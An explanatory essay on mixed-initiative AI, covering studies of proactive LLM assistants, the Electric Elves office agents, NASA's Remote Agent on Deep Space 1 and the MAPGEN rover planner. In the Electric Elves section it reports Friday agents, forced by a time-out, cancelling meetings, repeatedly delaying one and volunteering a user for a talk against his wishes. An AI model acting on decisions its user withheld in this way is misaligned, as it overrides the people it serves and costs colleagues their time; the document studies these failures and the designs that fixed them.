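Language models are far better than a 1997 rule at working out what someone is writing and producing something useful. Useful output may still be unwanted, and several experiments in 2025 and 2026 have tested whether people want it.

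In Horvitz's scheme, an unwanted question does much less harm than an unwanted action, but that may not hold when the work reflects on someone's ability. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) had 761 full-time workers in the United States imagine preparing a client presentation and receiving help, either requested or unrequested, from a colleague or ChatGPT. Unrequested help threatened their sense of competence more than requested help did. Those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the tool again, and expected less of it. Requested help was also more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague.

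A second experiment, with 571 people, compared offering help with providing it unasked. Both were more threatening than help on request, and the difference between the two was not significant. If the threat comes from the suggestion that you need help, asking first doesn't remove it. But the participants only read about a pop-up message, and never received any help that might have made up for the annoyance. The researchers also chose presentations as the task because people feel judged on them, whereas few people would feel insulted by an offer to find a free hour on Thursday.

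People who actually received help reacted differently in an experiment by Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*. Three groups of 22 participants solved sliding-block puzzles. The first group had no help, the second could request it by pressing a button, and the third set a timer in advance, for example to have the computer make five moves after ten idle seconds. Each puzzle started with $3, which fell by one cent per second and five cents per computer move, and participants received the average amount left as a bonus.

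Neither kind of help led to significantly more progress on the puzzles, and the timer group finished with less money than the group with no help. But people with the timer rated the helper's usefulness at 5.0 out of 7, against 4.1 for those with the button. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. The adjusted result is weak evidence, because both of those could depend on which version someone had. The helper was also an ordinary search algorithm that always knew the shortest solution, and participants had chosen when it would step in. The study suggests that people may welcome an interruption they have scheduled, but it doesn't show whether they would welcome one that a program has decided on.

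There is also some evidence that proactive software helps in practice. Luo and colleagues report that a proactive coding assistant built by Chen and colleagues made programmers more productive in a user study. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes another study, in which a hidden person played the AI while someone else wrote a story. The unrequested suggestions could make the writer more creative when they served as inspiration and didn't supply the text.

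What the program offers may matter as much as whether it asks first. *ProAgent* (2025) tested an assistant that uses sensor data from daily life. Of the 20 people who took part, 90% had never used a proactive assistant. They preferred concrete information, such as arrival times or price comparisons, to being asked whether they needed help, which they often found a needless interruption. For this kind of task, a designer might do better to show the arrival time quietly than to ask "Would you like some help?" That fits Horvitz's advice to do less when unsure, and asking may add too little here to be worth including.

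Choosing the moment is still difficult. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) describes a writing assistant that offers help after a period of inactivity or on request. Its designers chose these triggers so they could concentrate on what kind of help to give. A pause is as ambiguous now as it was in the 1990s, when Lumiere used it as one of its clues, because a writer who has stopped typing may be stuck, thinking or taking a break.

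Testing assistants on simulated users is cheaper than recruiting people, but the results depend heavily on the simulation. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) used language models to play the users. When GPT-5-mini played the user, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than GPT-5 (45.5% against 37.0%) while making proposals less than half as often. But different simulated users accepted anywhere from 35% to 77% of GPT-5's proposals. A developer who set LookOut's thresholds using one of these simulated users would get them badly wrong for another.

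People who set the thresholds themselves, as Horvitz let them do, may be mistaken about when they want help. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) varied the features of emails and recorded which ones people wanted help drafting. Their choices depended on the effort of writing the reply and not on urgency, which counts against lowering the threshold just because someone is in a hurry. People were also poor judges of what drove their own choices. LookOut's other source of information, whether people opened their calendars after reading a message, avoids that problem because it relies on what they did.

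## Electric Elves: office agents that pass decisions to people and take them back

LookOut's threshold rule relies on people answering a program's questions. Office workers often don't, because they are driving or in another meeting, while several colleagues may be waiting in a conference room to hear whether to start. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem with Electric Elves, which they built for their own group.

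Each researcher had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. If a researcher was running late, their Friday could reschedule the meeting and notify the other Fridays, which told their users. Friday could also order lunch and volunteer its user to present at a research meeting. According to *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002), Friday worked out where its user was from the calendar, activity on the user's computer, infrared signals inside the building, and a GPS receiver attached to a handheld organizer outside it. Other agents tracked visitors' flights. If a visitor was arriving the night before, the system faxed the hotel a welcome note with a list of good restaurants nearby.

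Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. It ordered so much food that the owner of a local Subway restaurant said "we might have to think about marketing to them", meaning the computers.

The group chose its presenters by auction. Each Friday agent could bid for its user, stating whether that person was capable and willing to present, and another agent decided when to close the bidding and who had won. Scerri and colleagues report seven auctions, five of which this agent settled without human help. In one of those five, it chose a researcher whose bid described him as willing but not capable. People settled the other two auctions because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

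### The five-minute time-out

Friday originally used decision trees to decide what to do. These are branching sets of questions that a program works out from past examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. It used the answers to learn one tree for choosing an action. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and used those answers to learn another tree for choosing when to ask.

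This worked well in early tests, but once Friday had asked a question, it waited indefinitely. Other people turned up for the meeting, heard nothing, and wasted their time. The researchers therefore added a time-out. If the user hadn't answered within five minutes, Friday took whatever action the first tree recommended. Performance improved, but when the system began running around the clock it made some serious mistakes:

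- Milind Tambe's Friday canceled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too broadly from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday canceled the group's weekly research meeting. The time-out had forced it to choose, and it chose wrongly.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
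- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had again learned too broad a rule from a few examples, and the time-out made it act on that rule.

Friday asked a question only when it had learned that the user wanted to make that kind of decision personally. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself, so the decisions it took over through the time-out were the ones its user had been least willing to give up.

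Five minutes was also far too short for some questions. Scerri and colleagues estimated that people took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computer, an hour to answer one on a handheld organizer, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If replies arrive at a constant average rate, 63% of people at their desks would answer within five minutes, as would 8% of those using organizers. Fewer than 1% of answers about presentations would arrive in that time, so Tambe was very unlikely to reply before the limit when asked whether he wanted to present.

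More training examples might eventually have fixed these problems, but Scerri and colleagues thought the system would need a very large number, and each one could cause someone to lose a meeting.

### Planning for silence

Their replacement was the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps for getting a decision. A step can give a person or an agent a limited time to decide, or change the arrangements with the rest of the team, usually by postponing something. For example, Friday might ask Ana whether she is coming to a meeting, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask her again, and then decide for itself. The sequence stops as soon as someone makes the decision.

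To compare strategies, Friday needs estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much waiting hurts the team, and how much postponing would hurt it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Ana's decision is worth 10 points and Friday's 4. She has a 50% chance of replying in each interval of a few minutes. Waiting loses the team a total of 1 point after one interval, 3 after two and 7 after three, because people get more annoyed the longer they wait. For simplicity, a reply comes at the end of an interval.

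| Friday's plan | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, take control back after one interval | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 | 6 |
| Ask, take control back after two | 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 | 6.5 |
| Ask, take control back after three | 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × (−3) | 6.25 |

In the second row, Ana has a 50% chance of replying in time, which gives 10 − 1 = 9. If she doesn't, Friday decides, which gives 4 − 1 = 3. The best plan is to wait for two intervals.

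Each extra interval of waiting offers a 50% chance of a decision worth 10 points instead of 4, an expected gain of 3 points. The delay subtracts 1 point for the first interval, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. Friday should stop waiting when the next interval would subtract more than 3 points.

Now suppose every interval costs 1 point, however long the wait has already been, and Ana's chance of replying stays at 50%. Another interval is then always worth the cost, so Friday should never take control back. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that a long wait justifies a time-out only if the cost of waiting is accelerating or the silence suggests that the person isn't going to answer.

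Postponing the meeting can help too. Suppose Ana still hasn't replied after two intervals, and Friday can postpone the meeting, which loses 1.5 points but resets the penalty for waiting. Friday then faces the original problem again. That was worth 6.5 points, so postponing is worth 6.5 − 1.5 = 5, compared with 4 for deciding immediately.

But if postponing always subtracts 1.5 points, the calculation will give the same result after the next two intervals, and Friday could keep postponing all afternoon. Scerri and colleagues prevented this by factoring in the number of earlier delays and effectively banning a fourth.

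The researchers' own figures suggest that taking control back matters much more than postponing the meeting. For a small meeting where the user was in the office and had an active part, they calculated a value of 14.8 if the agent decided at once and −277 if it asked the user and waited forever. Asking and later taking control back was worth 41.9, and adding a postponement raised this only to 42.05. If the user was away from the department, a postponement lowered the value from 31.4 to 28. For a large meeting with an absent user who had only a passive part, asking was worth no more than deciding at once. All these numbers depend on rough estimates of what people's time is worth, though it is hard to imagine estimates that would make waiting forever a good choice.

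This problem also arises outside offices. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers with different abilities and response times. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, the agent did best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then take over.

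### Markov decision processes

Ana's example has only one question in it. In a real office she might leave her desk, walk towards the meeting room or turn her phone off, and each of these changes the best plan. Friday handled this with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices whose results are uncertain. It consists of:

- the situations that can arise, called states
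- the actions available in each state
- the probability that an action leads from one state to another
- the reward or cost of each step.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how it was reached. If the past matters, the designer has to include it in the state. For instance, if the right response to Ana being late depends on how often Friday has already delayed the meeting, the state has to include the number of delays as well as her lateness.

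A program can solve such a process by starting with rough values for all the states. It works out the best action in each state from the values of the states that might follow, updates the values, and repeats these steps until the values settle. The result is a policy, which gives one best action for every state. Friday's process had 2,800 states for each meeting, mostly because it divided time very finely.

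Chalupsky and colleagues describe one of these policies. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user is still absent at the starting time, it waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. If the user arrives at any point, the state changes and Friday looks up the action for the new state, so it doesn't have to keep following an earlier choice.

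The penalties in the process directly address the old failures. A wrong cancellation carries a large penalty, so Friday asks before canceling. One long delay is penalized less than several short ones. If Friday's judgment is poor, it can postpone instead of guessing.

The research presentation auctions were all fairly similar, so the model predicted that one fixed strategy would be enough: leave the decision with the human team leader for a while, then take it back. Scerri and colleagues replaced the whole process for this decision with three lines of code. In three auctions they checked, the short code would have closed the bidding with 26%, 20% and 23% of the time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the full process, a difference of a few hours at most.

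### Seven months in the office

None of the four failures happened again after the change. The remaining mistakes were usually small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings canceled because of travel, and the agents usually made at least half of these delays on their own. Group members sent each other very few emails about running late.

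This evidence is better than the evidence for LookOut, because people relied on the system for months and the designers reported its worst mistakes. But Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe were among the users, and they had no comparison group. They counted how often the agents delayed meetings, but not how often a delay was the right decision. The group may have delayed more meetings because Friday made it easy.

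The researchers also tested how the policy changed when they varied the penalty for changing plans. When the penalty was low, Friday could postpone a meeting without asking. When it was very high, postponing was clearly the wrong choice, and Friday more often announced that the user wasn't coming. Friday asked most often when the penalty was in between, because the best choice was least certain then.

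The value of colleagues' time had a similar effect, but for a more worrying reason. When keeping them waiting was very harmful, Friday stopped asking even though its own decisions were poor, because the risk of getting no answer was too great. By this calculation, a well-designed agent will consult people more as the stakes rise if the danger is a wrong decision, but less if the danger is a late one.

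Users sometimes wanted to overrule the calculation, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions and states. Some users forbade Friday to reschedule meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them when they knew they would always answer, such as when they were in their offices at meeting time. If the constraints ruled out every action in a state, Friday also had to avoid any action that could lead to that state.

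A constraint is stronger than a penalty, because no expected benefit can outweigh it. Scerri and colleagues combined the constraints from all the users, ten in total, and these eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states. No single user was willing or able to supply that many, so Friday still had many decisions to calculate. The guarantees also depend on what Friday can detect. A rule for when Ana is in her office doesn't help if the sensors place her in the parking lot. And if she makes Friday ask her every time, then leaves her phone at home, her colleagues will again be left waiting in the conference room for an answer.

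The users adapted to the agents as well. Some arrived a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Nobody had designed the system to make people hurry, and its reward function included no penalty for doing so.

### What still went wrong

*Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) discusses privacy and social norms alongside adjustable autonomy. The project began as research on how software agents coordinate with each other, and the team hadn't anticipated these other issues. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, files the retrospective under assistants that "failed to maintain social norms".

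Friday's design caused part of the privacy problem. It continually posted its user's location on a web page. Colleagues found the page useful and often consulted it, but users felt they had less privacy. Some also worried about the security of the credit card numbers they gave Friday for lunch orders. Taking the page down would have helped, but Friday would still have needed to track users' locations, its main evidence of whether they would arrive on time and how quickly they would answer a question. An agent with less information about its user will have to interrupt or guess more often.

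Friday caused a social problem by making small lapses official. If Ana is two minutes late, her colleagues normally chat until she arrives. But once an agent announces a 15-minute delay, everyone knows she was late and has to change their plans.

Friday's mathematics also made the weak assumption that any answer from a user was correct, so the only risk in asking was that no answer would come. In later work on simulated disaster response, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) report in *RIAACT* that human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse, and conclude that such a team can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject human input. If Ana's decision were worth 3 points instead of 10, Friday should decide at once without asking her. This is a difficult result for anyone who wants people to stay in charge, because the argument for consulting them depends on their being better at the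 decision.

Scerri and colleagues also acknowledged that Friday considered each decision in isolation. If it sends Ana six questions at once, she is less likely to answer any of them promptly. They suggested that future agents might make a decision and let the user reverse it where possible, which would remove much of the need to ask the user and wait for a reply.

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) addresses a related weakness. It adds the state of the interaction to the Markov decision process: who has the initiative, how the person is likely to respond, and whether the task is going normally or needs rescuing. An agent can then consider how asking a question now will affect the person's attention later. If the person is becoming less engaged, the agent might delay, ask for confirmation or carry on alone, whichever leads to the best results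 over the whole task.

In an example from Shekhar and colleagues, a robot has to cross a bridge. If there is snow on the bridge, a person must steer, even if the robot estimates that crossing alone would be more efficient. Shekhar and colleagues prove that the enlarged problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so existing methods can solve it. Their short paper doesn't measure how well this works with real people, whose attention is much harder to estimate than their distance from a meeting room. It also covers only one person and one agent, and leaves teams for later work.

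## Remote Agent: a planner in command of a spacecraft

Friday could ask its user a question at any time, even if the answer came slowly. A spacecraft far from Earth usually can't, because it has full contact with the ground only at scheduled times. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how engineers normally deal with this. The engineers write a sequence of dozens or hundreds of timed commands and often test it on a simulator before sending it up. A program on the spacecraft then issues each command at its set time.

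This works well until something breaks. The spacecraft then typically drops the sequence and enters a safe mode, where it does little beyond keeping itself working until people decide what to do, missing its planned observations. Engineers made exceptions for maneuvers that couldn't wait. The Cassini probe could switch to its backup engine and restart the sequence while entering orbit around Saturn, but its developers had to design that ability specifically for that maneuver.

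The alternative is goal-based commanding, in which people send the spacecraft goals and software on board works out the commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of telling a spacecraft to photograph certain asteroids over the next week while running its engine 90% of the time. NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the Remote Agent software to work this way. In May 1999 it took control of Deep Space 1, a probe NASA had launched to test 12 new technologies. The probe was then, according to NASA, more than 96 million kilometers away, so a radio signal took over five minutes to reach it.

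### From a goal to an engine command

The goal list for the test had only two entries. One was to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit from pictures of asteroids. The other was to run the ion engine, which gives a weak but sustained push, for at most 12 hours.

The engine goal went first to the planner-scheduler, which got the duration and direction of thrust from the navigation software and put a thrusting task on a timeline for the engine. Under the rules in its model of the spacecraft, the engine had to be in standby immediately before and after thrusting, the probe had to point in one direction throughout, the camera couldn't take pictures during the task, and the task needed 2,416 watts. The planner added a turn to the required direction, got the length of the turn from the attitude control software, and checked that there was enough power. When tasks conflicted, it backed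 up and tried another arrangement. A plan of 15 to 25 activities took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

The executive then carried out the plan. If the engine was in standby, the executive made sure the power was on, sent the command to set the thrust level, and waited for confirmation before commanding the attitude control system to switch to the mode for steering under thrust. If the engine was already running, the executive only had to send one command to change the thrust. It also kept checking the conditions each task relied on. For example, if a task needed the camera on and the camera's switch went off, the executive tried to turn it on again.

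The third program, Livingstone, compared the executive's commands with the sensor readings to work out the state of each component. It used model-based diagnosis. It had a description of how each component behaves when working and when broken, and it searched for the most likely combination of states that fitted the readings. Conventional fault software instead follows rules that programmers write for particular symptoms.

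Suppose the executive turns the camera on, but the switch sensor reads "off" while another sensor shows a normal current. Suppose also that each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the switch has a 1 in 500 chance of being stuck off. A broken switch sensor would explain both readings. A stuck switch and a faulty current sensor would also explain them, but the probability of both failures together is 1 in 500,000. A broken switch sensor is therefore 500 times as likely, and a fixed rule that treated "off" as a failed switch would have led to a pointless repair. Each component also had an "unknown" state, so Livingstone could report a failure that no engineer had foreseen.

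Neither repair nor replanning required a person. Livingstone used the same model to find the least demanding repair, such as repeating a command or resetting a device. If the repair worked within the spare time allowed for the task, the plan continued. Otherwise the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into standby and requested a new plan from the planner that accounted for the failure.

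The probe's ordinary flight software could take control back from Remote Agent. Its fault protection responded at a slightly higher threshold, so Remote Agent had the first chance to fix a problem. If Remote Agent was too slow, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the problem itself. People on the ground could also shut Remote Agent down with one command. The fault protection's takeover resembles Friday's time-out, except that simpler software replaces more sophisticated software.

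### The flight test

Remote Agent was originally meant to be part of the probe's main flight software. In March 1997 the project changed its software plans and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. The team prepared a 12-hour run, using a plan made on the ground, to build confidence before a six-day run with planning on board. In March 1999 the project asked the team to leave the camera on between uses and limit thrusting to about 12 hours, so the team shortened the six-day run to two days. An unrelated fault on the probe then used up more of the schedule, leaving only the week of 17 May. The project agreed to skip the 12-hour run and go straight to the two-day run.

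Bernard and colleagues call this strong evidence of the project's confidence in Remote Agent. They may be right, but with a week left the project also had little time to introduce the software gradually.

The run started shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May. Almost at once the planner began backtracking and trying alternatives much more than in a rehearsal the day before, which worried the team. It still produced a correct plan. The extra backtracking turned out to come from a file of asteroid targets that differed from the copy on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem.

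Next, in the first simulated fault, false readings made the camera's switch appear stuck on. The executive tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, then stopped, and the planner produced a new plan that left the camera on. The probe turned to photograph asteroids and started its ion engine.

At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had failed to command the engine to stop. Its messages to the ground showed that the software was still running but had stopped carrying out the plan. The probe was in no apparent danger. The team used low-level commands to get more information from the executive, then ended the run with about 70% of the test's objectives met.

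By late afternoon they had found the bug. Two parts of the executive each checked for a signal before starting to wait for one, and could miss a signal that arrived between the check and the wait. Each ended up waiting for a signal that only the other could send, which programmers call a deadlock. They usually prevent this error by making the check and the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt, but somebody had left that protection out.

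People found the bug, a deadlock in the executive's code, with help from detailed messages that the designers had set the software to send. Livingstone could not diagnose it because its model covered switches, valves and other hardware, not the executive's own code. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) is therefore generous in crediting Remote Agent with supplying all the clues needed to diagnose the problem.

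The team wrote a correction and, overnight, put together a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. The project accepted the run but refused to send the correction because it needed more testing. Based on experience on the ground, the project judged that the bug was very unlikely to recur within six hours. The same kind of evidence had failed to predict Tuesday's deadlock, so the team sensibly prepared a procedure in case it happened again.

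The second run, on Friday, 21 May, included three more simulated faults. Remote Agent restored communication with an electronics unit by resetting it, and correctly attributed another fault to a sensor rather than to the device the sensor monitored. It then diagnosed that one of a pair of thruster valves had stuck shut. It couldn't identify which valve, but switching to another set of thrusters would solve the problem either way.

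*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, also describes a real fault. Supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence. Its estimate of the engine's state was wrong for the rest of the run, but this did no harm.

Remote Agent met 100% of its test objectives. Each objective was to demonstrate an ability, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a failure, so Remote Agent could meet them all despite two unplanned software problems in about 35 hours. The test showed that the approach could work on a real spacecraft, but it was far too short to show that the approach was reliable.

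### What the operators asked for

The designers' first prototype, in 1995, automated as much as possible. Pell and colleagues report that this changed once they began working with mission operators, who wanted to choose how much to hand over. Bernard and colleagues list six resulting levels:

| Level | What people prepare on the ground | What happens on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate commands | The flight software obeys them without the executive |
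| 2 | A traditional sequence | The executive runs it |
| 3 | A complete plan | The executive runs it |
| 4 | A complete plan, sent as goals | The planner checks it and the executive runs it |
| 5 | A plan with some goals left open | The planner fills the gaps and the executive runs it |
| 6 | Goals only | The planner makes the plan and the executive runs it |

The levels depend mostly on how much detail people send, so they can differ between activities. Operators could specify a delicate science observation in detail and leave routine cruising to the planner. For a ten-year flight to Pluto, Pell and colleagues suggest automating the cruise but having people plan much of the one-day flyby.

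Operators could also put direct commands among the goals. This was risky because the planner reserved time for a file of such commands but had no information about what was in it, so it couldn't warn operators of conflicts. If they wanted a fast turn to shake loose a jammed solar panel, they had to make sure it didn't coincide with a photograph that needed the probe to stay still.

This was hard because the operators no longer knew exactly what the spacecraft was doing at any moment. They could force it into standby first, but then they lost whatever it was working on. Often they could send information instead, telling Livingstone that a device it had diagnosed as broken was healthy, or telling the executive to treat a working one as unusable. They might leave a failing data recorder unused for weeks to save it for an important observation. If they wrongly declared a device healthy, Remote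 Agent would lose some time trying it and detecting the failure again.

Pell and colleagues wanted operators to start with traditional commands and hand over more control as the software improved and they came to trust it. Their stated aim was to minimize the need for people to step in while maximizing their ability to do so. Shneiderman later called for something similar, high automation combined with high human control. But the version on Deep Space 1 had only some of these features. For instance, operators could update only part of the spacecraft models without a full software upgrade, and the flight test was too short for a gradual handover.

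### Testing, trust and new jobs

A planner can produce far more plans than anyone can test. On one of the most realistic simulators, the team could run only 10 tests in four weeks, so they did most of their testing on faster but cruder machines. Early planner tests also assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when real turns could take over an hour.

During the two-day run, the planner might have had to replan at any of 172,800 seconds. The team worked out the 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. The tests exposed two new bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5% of starting moments.

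As the flight approached, the team increasingly chose to leave known bugs in the software. A board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10, because each fix would have needed new tests. It was often safer to fly with a bug and avoid the situation that triggered it.

None of this caught the deadlock. According to JPL, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing it. A bug that affected one run in a thousand would have had about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that many runs. Yet the deadlock appeared in the first run in space. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that testers hadn't anticipated the conditions that set it off.

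They had found the same kind of error in another part of the code two years earlier, using a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. Building the simplified version took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took another week. The check found five errors that the developers admitted testing would probably have missed. Bernard and colleagues concluded that they had focused too much on testing the spacecraft models and too little on the general programs that used them, and they recommended using a model checker on those programs. The programs are the same on every mission, so one thorough check could serve many spacecraft.

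The spacecraft team trusted the planner least. To reassure them, the developers ran a copy on the ground to predict what the planner in space would do. When the two differed on the first day, the developers were uneasy too, and they later recognized that their reaction resembled their critics' objections. They argued that operators should build confidence from tests of each component behavior rather than expect to predict every detail. This seems reasonable for the planner, which had been tested on the individual steps, but it wouldn't have helped with the deadlock, which came from two pieces of code interacting.

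The work also moved to different people. Operators had to write goals instead of sequences, but only one or two members of the Remote Agent team knew how to do this, and the validation report calls it a "black art". Software specialists had written the spacecraft models after questioning the engineers, and knowledge of each subsystem was spread across three teams. Bernard and colleagues recommended tools that would let engineers write the models and operators set the goals themselves. They also expected Remote Agent, which cost $8 million to develop, to reduce operating costs, but they couldn't measure any savings in such a short test with the developers watching around the clock.

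### Earth Observing-1

The most extensive follow-up to Remote Agent was the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) reports that AI software controlled the satellite experimentally from 2003 and became its primary operations system in November 2004. This longer period of use is much better evidence of reliability than Remote Agent's two runs in one week, although a satellite orbiting the Earth is easier to rescue than a distant probe.

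The software analyzed pictures on board for events such as volcanic eruptions, floods, and the freezing and thawing of water. If it detected one, a planner called CASPER could change the schedule to take more pictures. Remote Agent had worked out how to achieve goals from people or the navigation software, but this system could also react to its own pictures before anyone on the ground had seen them. It therefore had more initiative, within limits scientists set by choosing what it should look for.

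CASPER broke less with existing practice than this suggests. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2004) explain in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* that its core came from a planner already in use on the ground. NASA Tech Briefs reported that engineers were adapting the experiment's software for the Mars Odyssey orbiter and the Mars Exploration Rovers.

Even so, most mission managers considered software like Remote Agent too risky and chose not to fly it. Some onboard autonomy did spread, and Perseverance, NASA's newest Mars rover, can steer around obstacles by itself. But for the daily plans of the two rovers that reached Mars in 2004, NASA kept the planner on Earth, where people could change its plans before the rovers carried them out.

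## MAPGEN: people and a planner building each day's plan for two Mars rovers

People and planners were building plans together before MAPGEN. During the 1990s, James Allen's group at the University of Rochester built a series of programs called TRAINS, which planned rail transport in conversation with a person. In TRAINS-95, the person plays a manager who has to get several engines to their destinations. The manager sees a map of cities and tracks and talks or types to the program. Bad weather or track repairs can disrupt part of the plan partway through. If the manager asks for a route to go through a particular city, the program works out which route the manager means, then looks for a new one that changes the existing plan as little as possible.

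On such a simple map, a program could easily find all the routes by itself. Allen, Schubert and Ferguson (1997) explain in *Planning in Complex Worlds via Mixed-Initiative Interaction* that they weakened their route planner because they doubted anyone would ever build a perfect one for a realistic problem. It could plan only stretches of fewer than four hops between cities, and it picked a path at random, so the manager had to keep correcting it.

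Allen, Miller and colleagues report in *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* that all their subjects solved problems with minimal training. Speaking was considerably more efficient than typing, even though the speech recognizer had a word error rate of 30%. This is good evidence that people can plan by talking to a program. It doesn't show whether a person and the program together do better than a good planner alone, because the designers had made sure that the program needed help.

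Recordings of people planning together provided a better argument for conversation. In an hour of dialogue, Allen and colleagues found that only 23% of the utterances suggested a course of action, while 25% compared options. Much of the rest established facts, cleared up misunderstandings or dealt with how to tackle the problem. People often work out what they want while planning, so they can't list all their goals at the start. In *TRAINS-95*, Ferguson, Allen and Miller found it difficult to see how conventional planning software would fit into a conversational planning system. The group's next program, TRIPS, used speech and graphical displays for problems in transport logistics, and its builders let visitors at demonstrations try it with very little guidance.

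### A plan for every Martian day

The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004. NASA expected dust on their solar panels to end the mission after about 90 sols, or Martian days. Each rover sent its data late in the afternoon, shut down overnight and needed new instructions in the morning. At first this left people on Earth 19.5 hours to study the data, choose goals, make a plan, turn it into commands and check them. The team lived on Mars time, so they got up about 40 minutes later every day, because a sol is that much longer than a day on Earth.

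The scientists asked for more observations than the rover could make, because they had only rough estimates of the available energy, time and data storage at that stage and didn't want to waste any. The Tactical Activity Planner, a member of the operations team, then had to fit as many requests as possible around the engineering work while obeying the flight rules, which set out how to operate the rover safely. This step alone could take four hours. Afterwards the Tactical Activity Planner presented the plan at a meeting where scientists and engineers criticized it and decided whether to approve it.

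Spacecraft operators traditionally made such plans by hand and used software mainly to simulate them and find rule violations. JPL's existing editor, APGEN, displayed activities on a timeline and calculated their use of power and other resources, but it couldn't help fix the problems it found. MAPGEN combined APGEN with EUROPA, a planner from NASA's Ames Research Center.

### Three activities and a flight rule

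EUROPA is a constraint-based planner. It treats the start time of each activity as an unknown, and the rules as limits on these unknowns.

Suppose a rover has to test a joint in its arm, drive to a new spot and photograph a panorama there, all between 10:00 and 15:00 (the times are invented). A flight rule forbids moving the arm while the rover is driving, but the test can come before or after the drive. The planner has to pick an order, and it puts the arm test first.

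It can now calculate when each activity could start by counting forward from 10:00 and back from 15:00. The arm test takes an hour, so the drive can't start before 11:00. The drive takes 90 minutes, so the panorama can't start before 12:30. The panorama takes half an hour and has to end by 15:00, so it has to start by 14:30, the drive by 13:00 and the arm test by 12:00.

| Activity | Length | Earliest start | Latest start |
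|---|---|---|---|
| Arm test | 60 minutes | 10:00 | 12:00 |
| Drive | 90 minutes | 11:00 | 13:00 |
| Panorama | 30 minutes | 12:30 | 14:30 |

Researchers call this calculation propagation, because each limit spreads to the other activities. It produces a flexible plan, which gives every activity a range of start times. Each time in a range belongs to at least one valid plan, but not every combination works. For example, if the arm test starts at 12:00, the drive has to start at exactly 13:00. The program therefore repeats the propagation after every choice.

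Propagation is fast for simple limits, such as "at least 30 minutes after". Rules like the one about the arm take longer because the planner may have to try many different orders of activities, and a typical rover plan can contain hundreds of them.

Some limits also changed daily. For example, three images meant to track changes in the atmosphere might have to be taken an hour apart to be useful. The lead scientist and an engineer entered such requirements in a separate program, the Constraint Editor. NASA acknowledged that doing this without mistakes or omissions was very difficult. MAPGEN enforced whatever they entered, so an error could lead to a plan that the program showed as valid even though it had no scientific value.

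### Moving one activity and repairing the rest

The operator sees one schedule from the flexible plan. Suppose it has the arm test at 10:00, the drive at 11:00 and the panorama at 13:30, a time the operator chose for better light. If the operator drags the arm test to 11:00, the program moves the drive to 12:00 because the two would otherwise overlap. It keeps the panorama at 13:30 because the drive will finish at that time.

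MAPGEN makes these repairs by keeping the schedule from before the change as a reference and choosing the valid schedule closest to it. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes this as the key to making the automation feel natural. A program that replanned from scratch might find an equally good schedule, but the operator would have to check all of it again. Keeping changes small also preserves choices that the operator made for reasons that aren't in the program's data, such as the light at 13:30.

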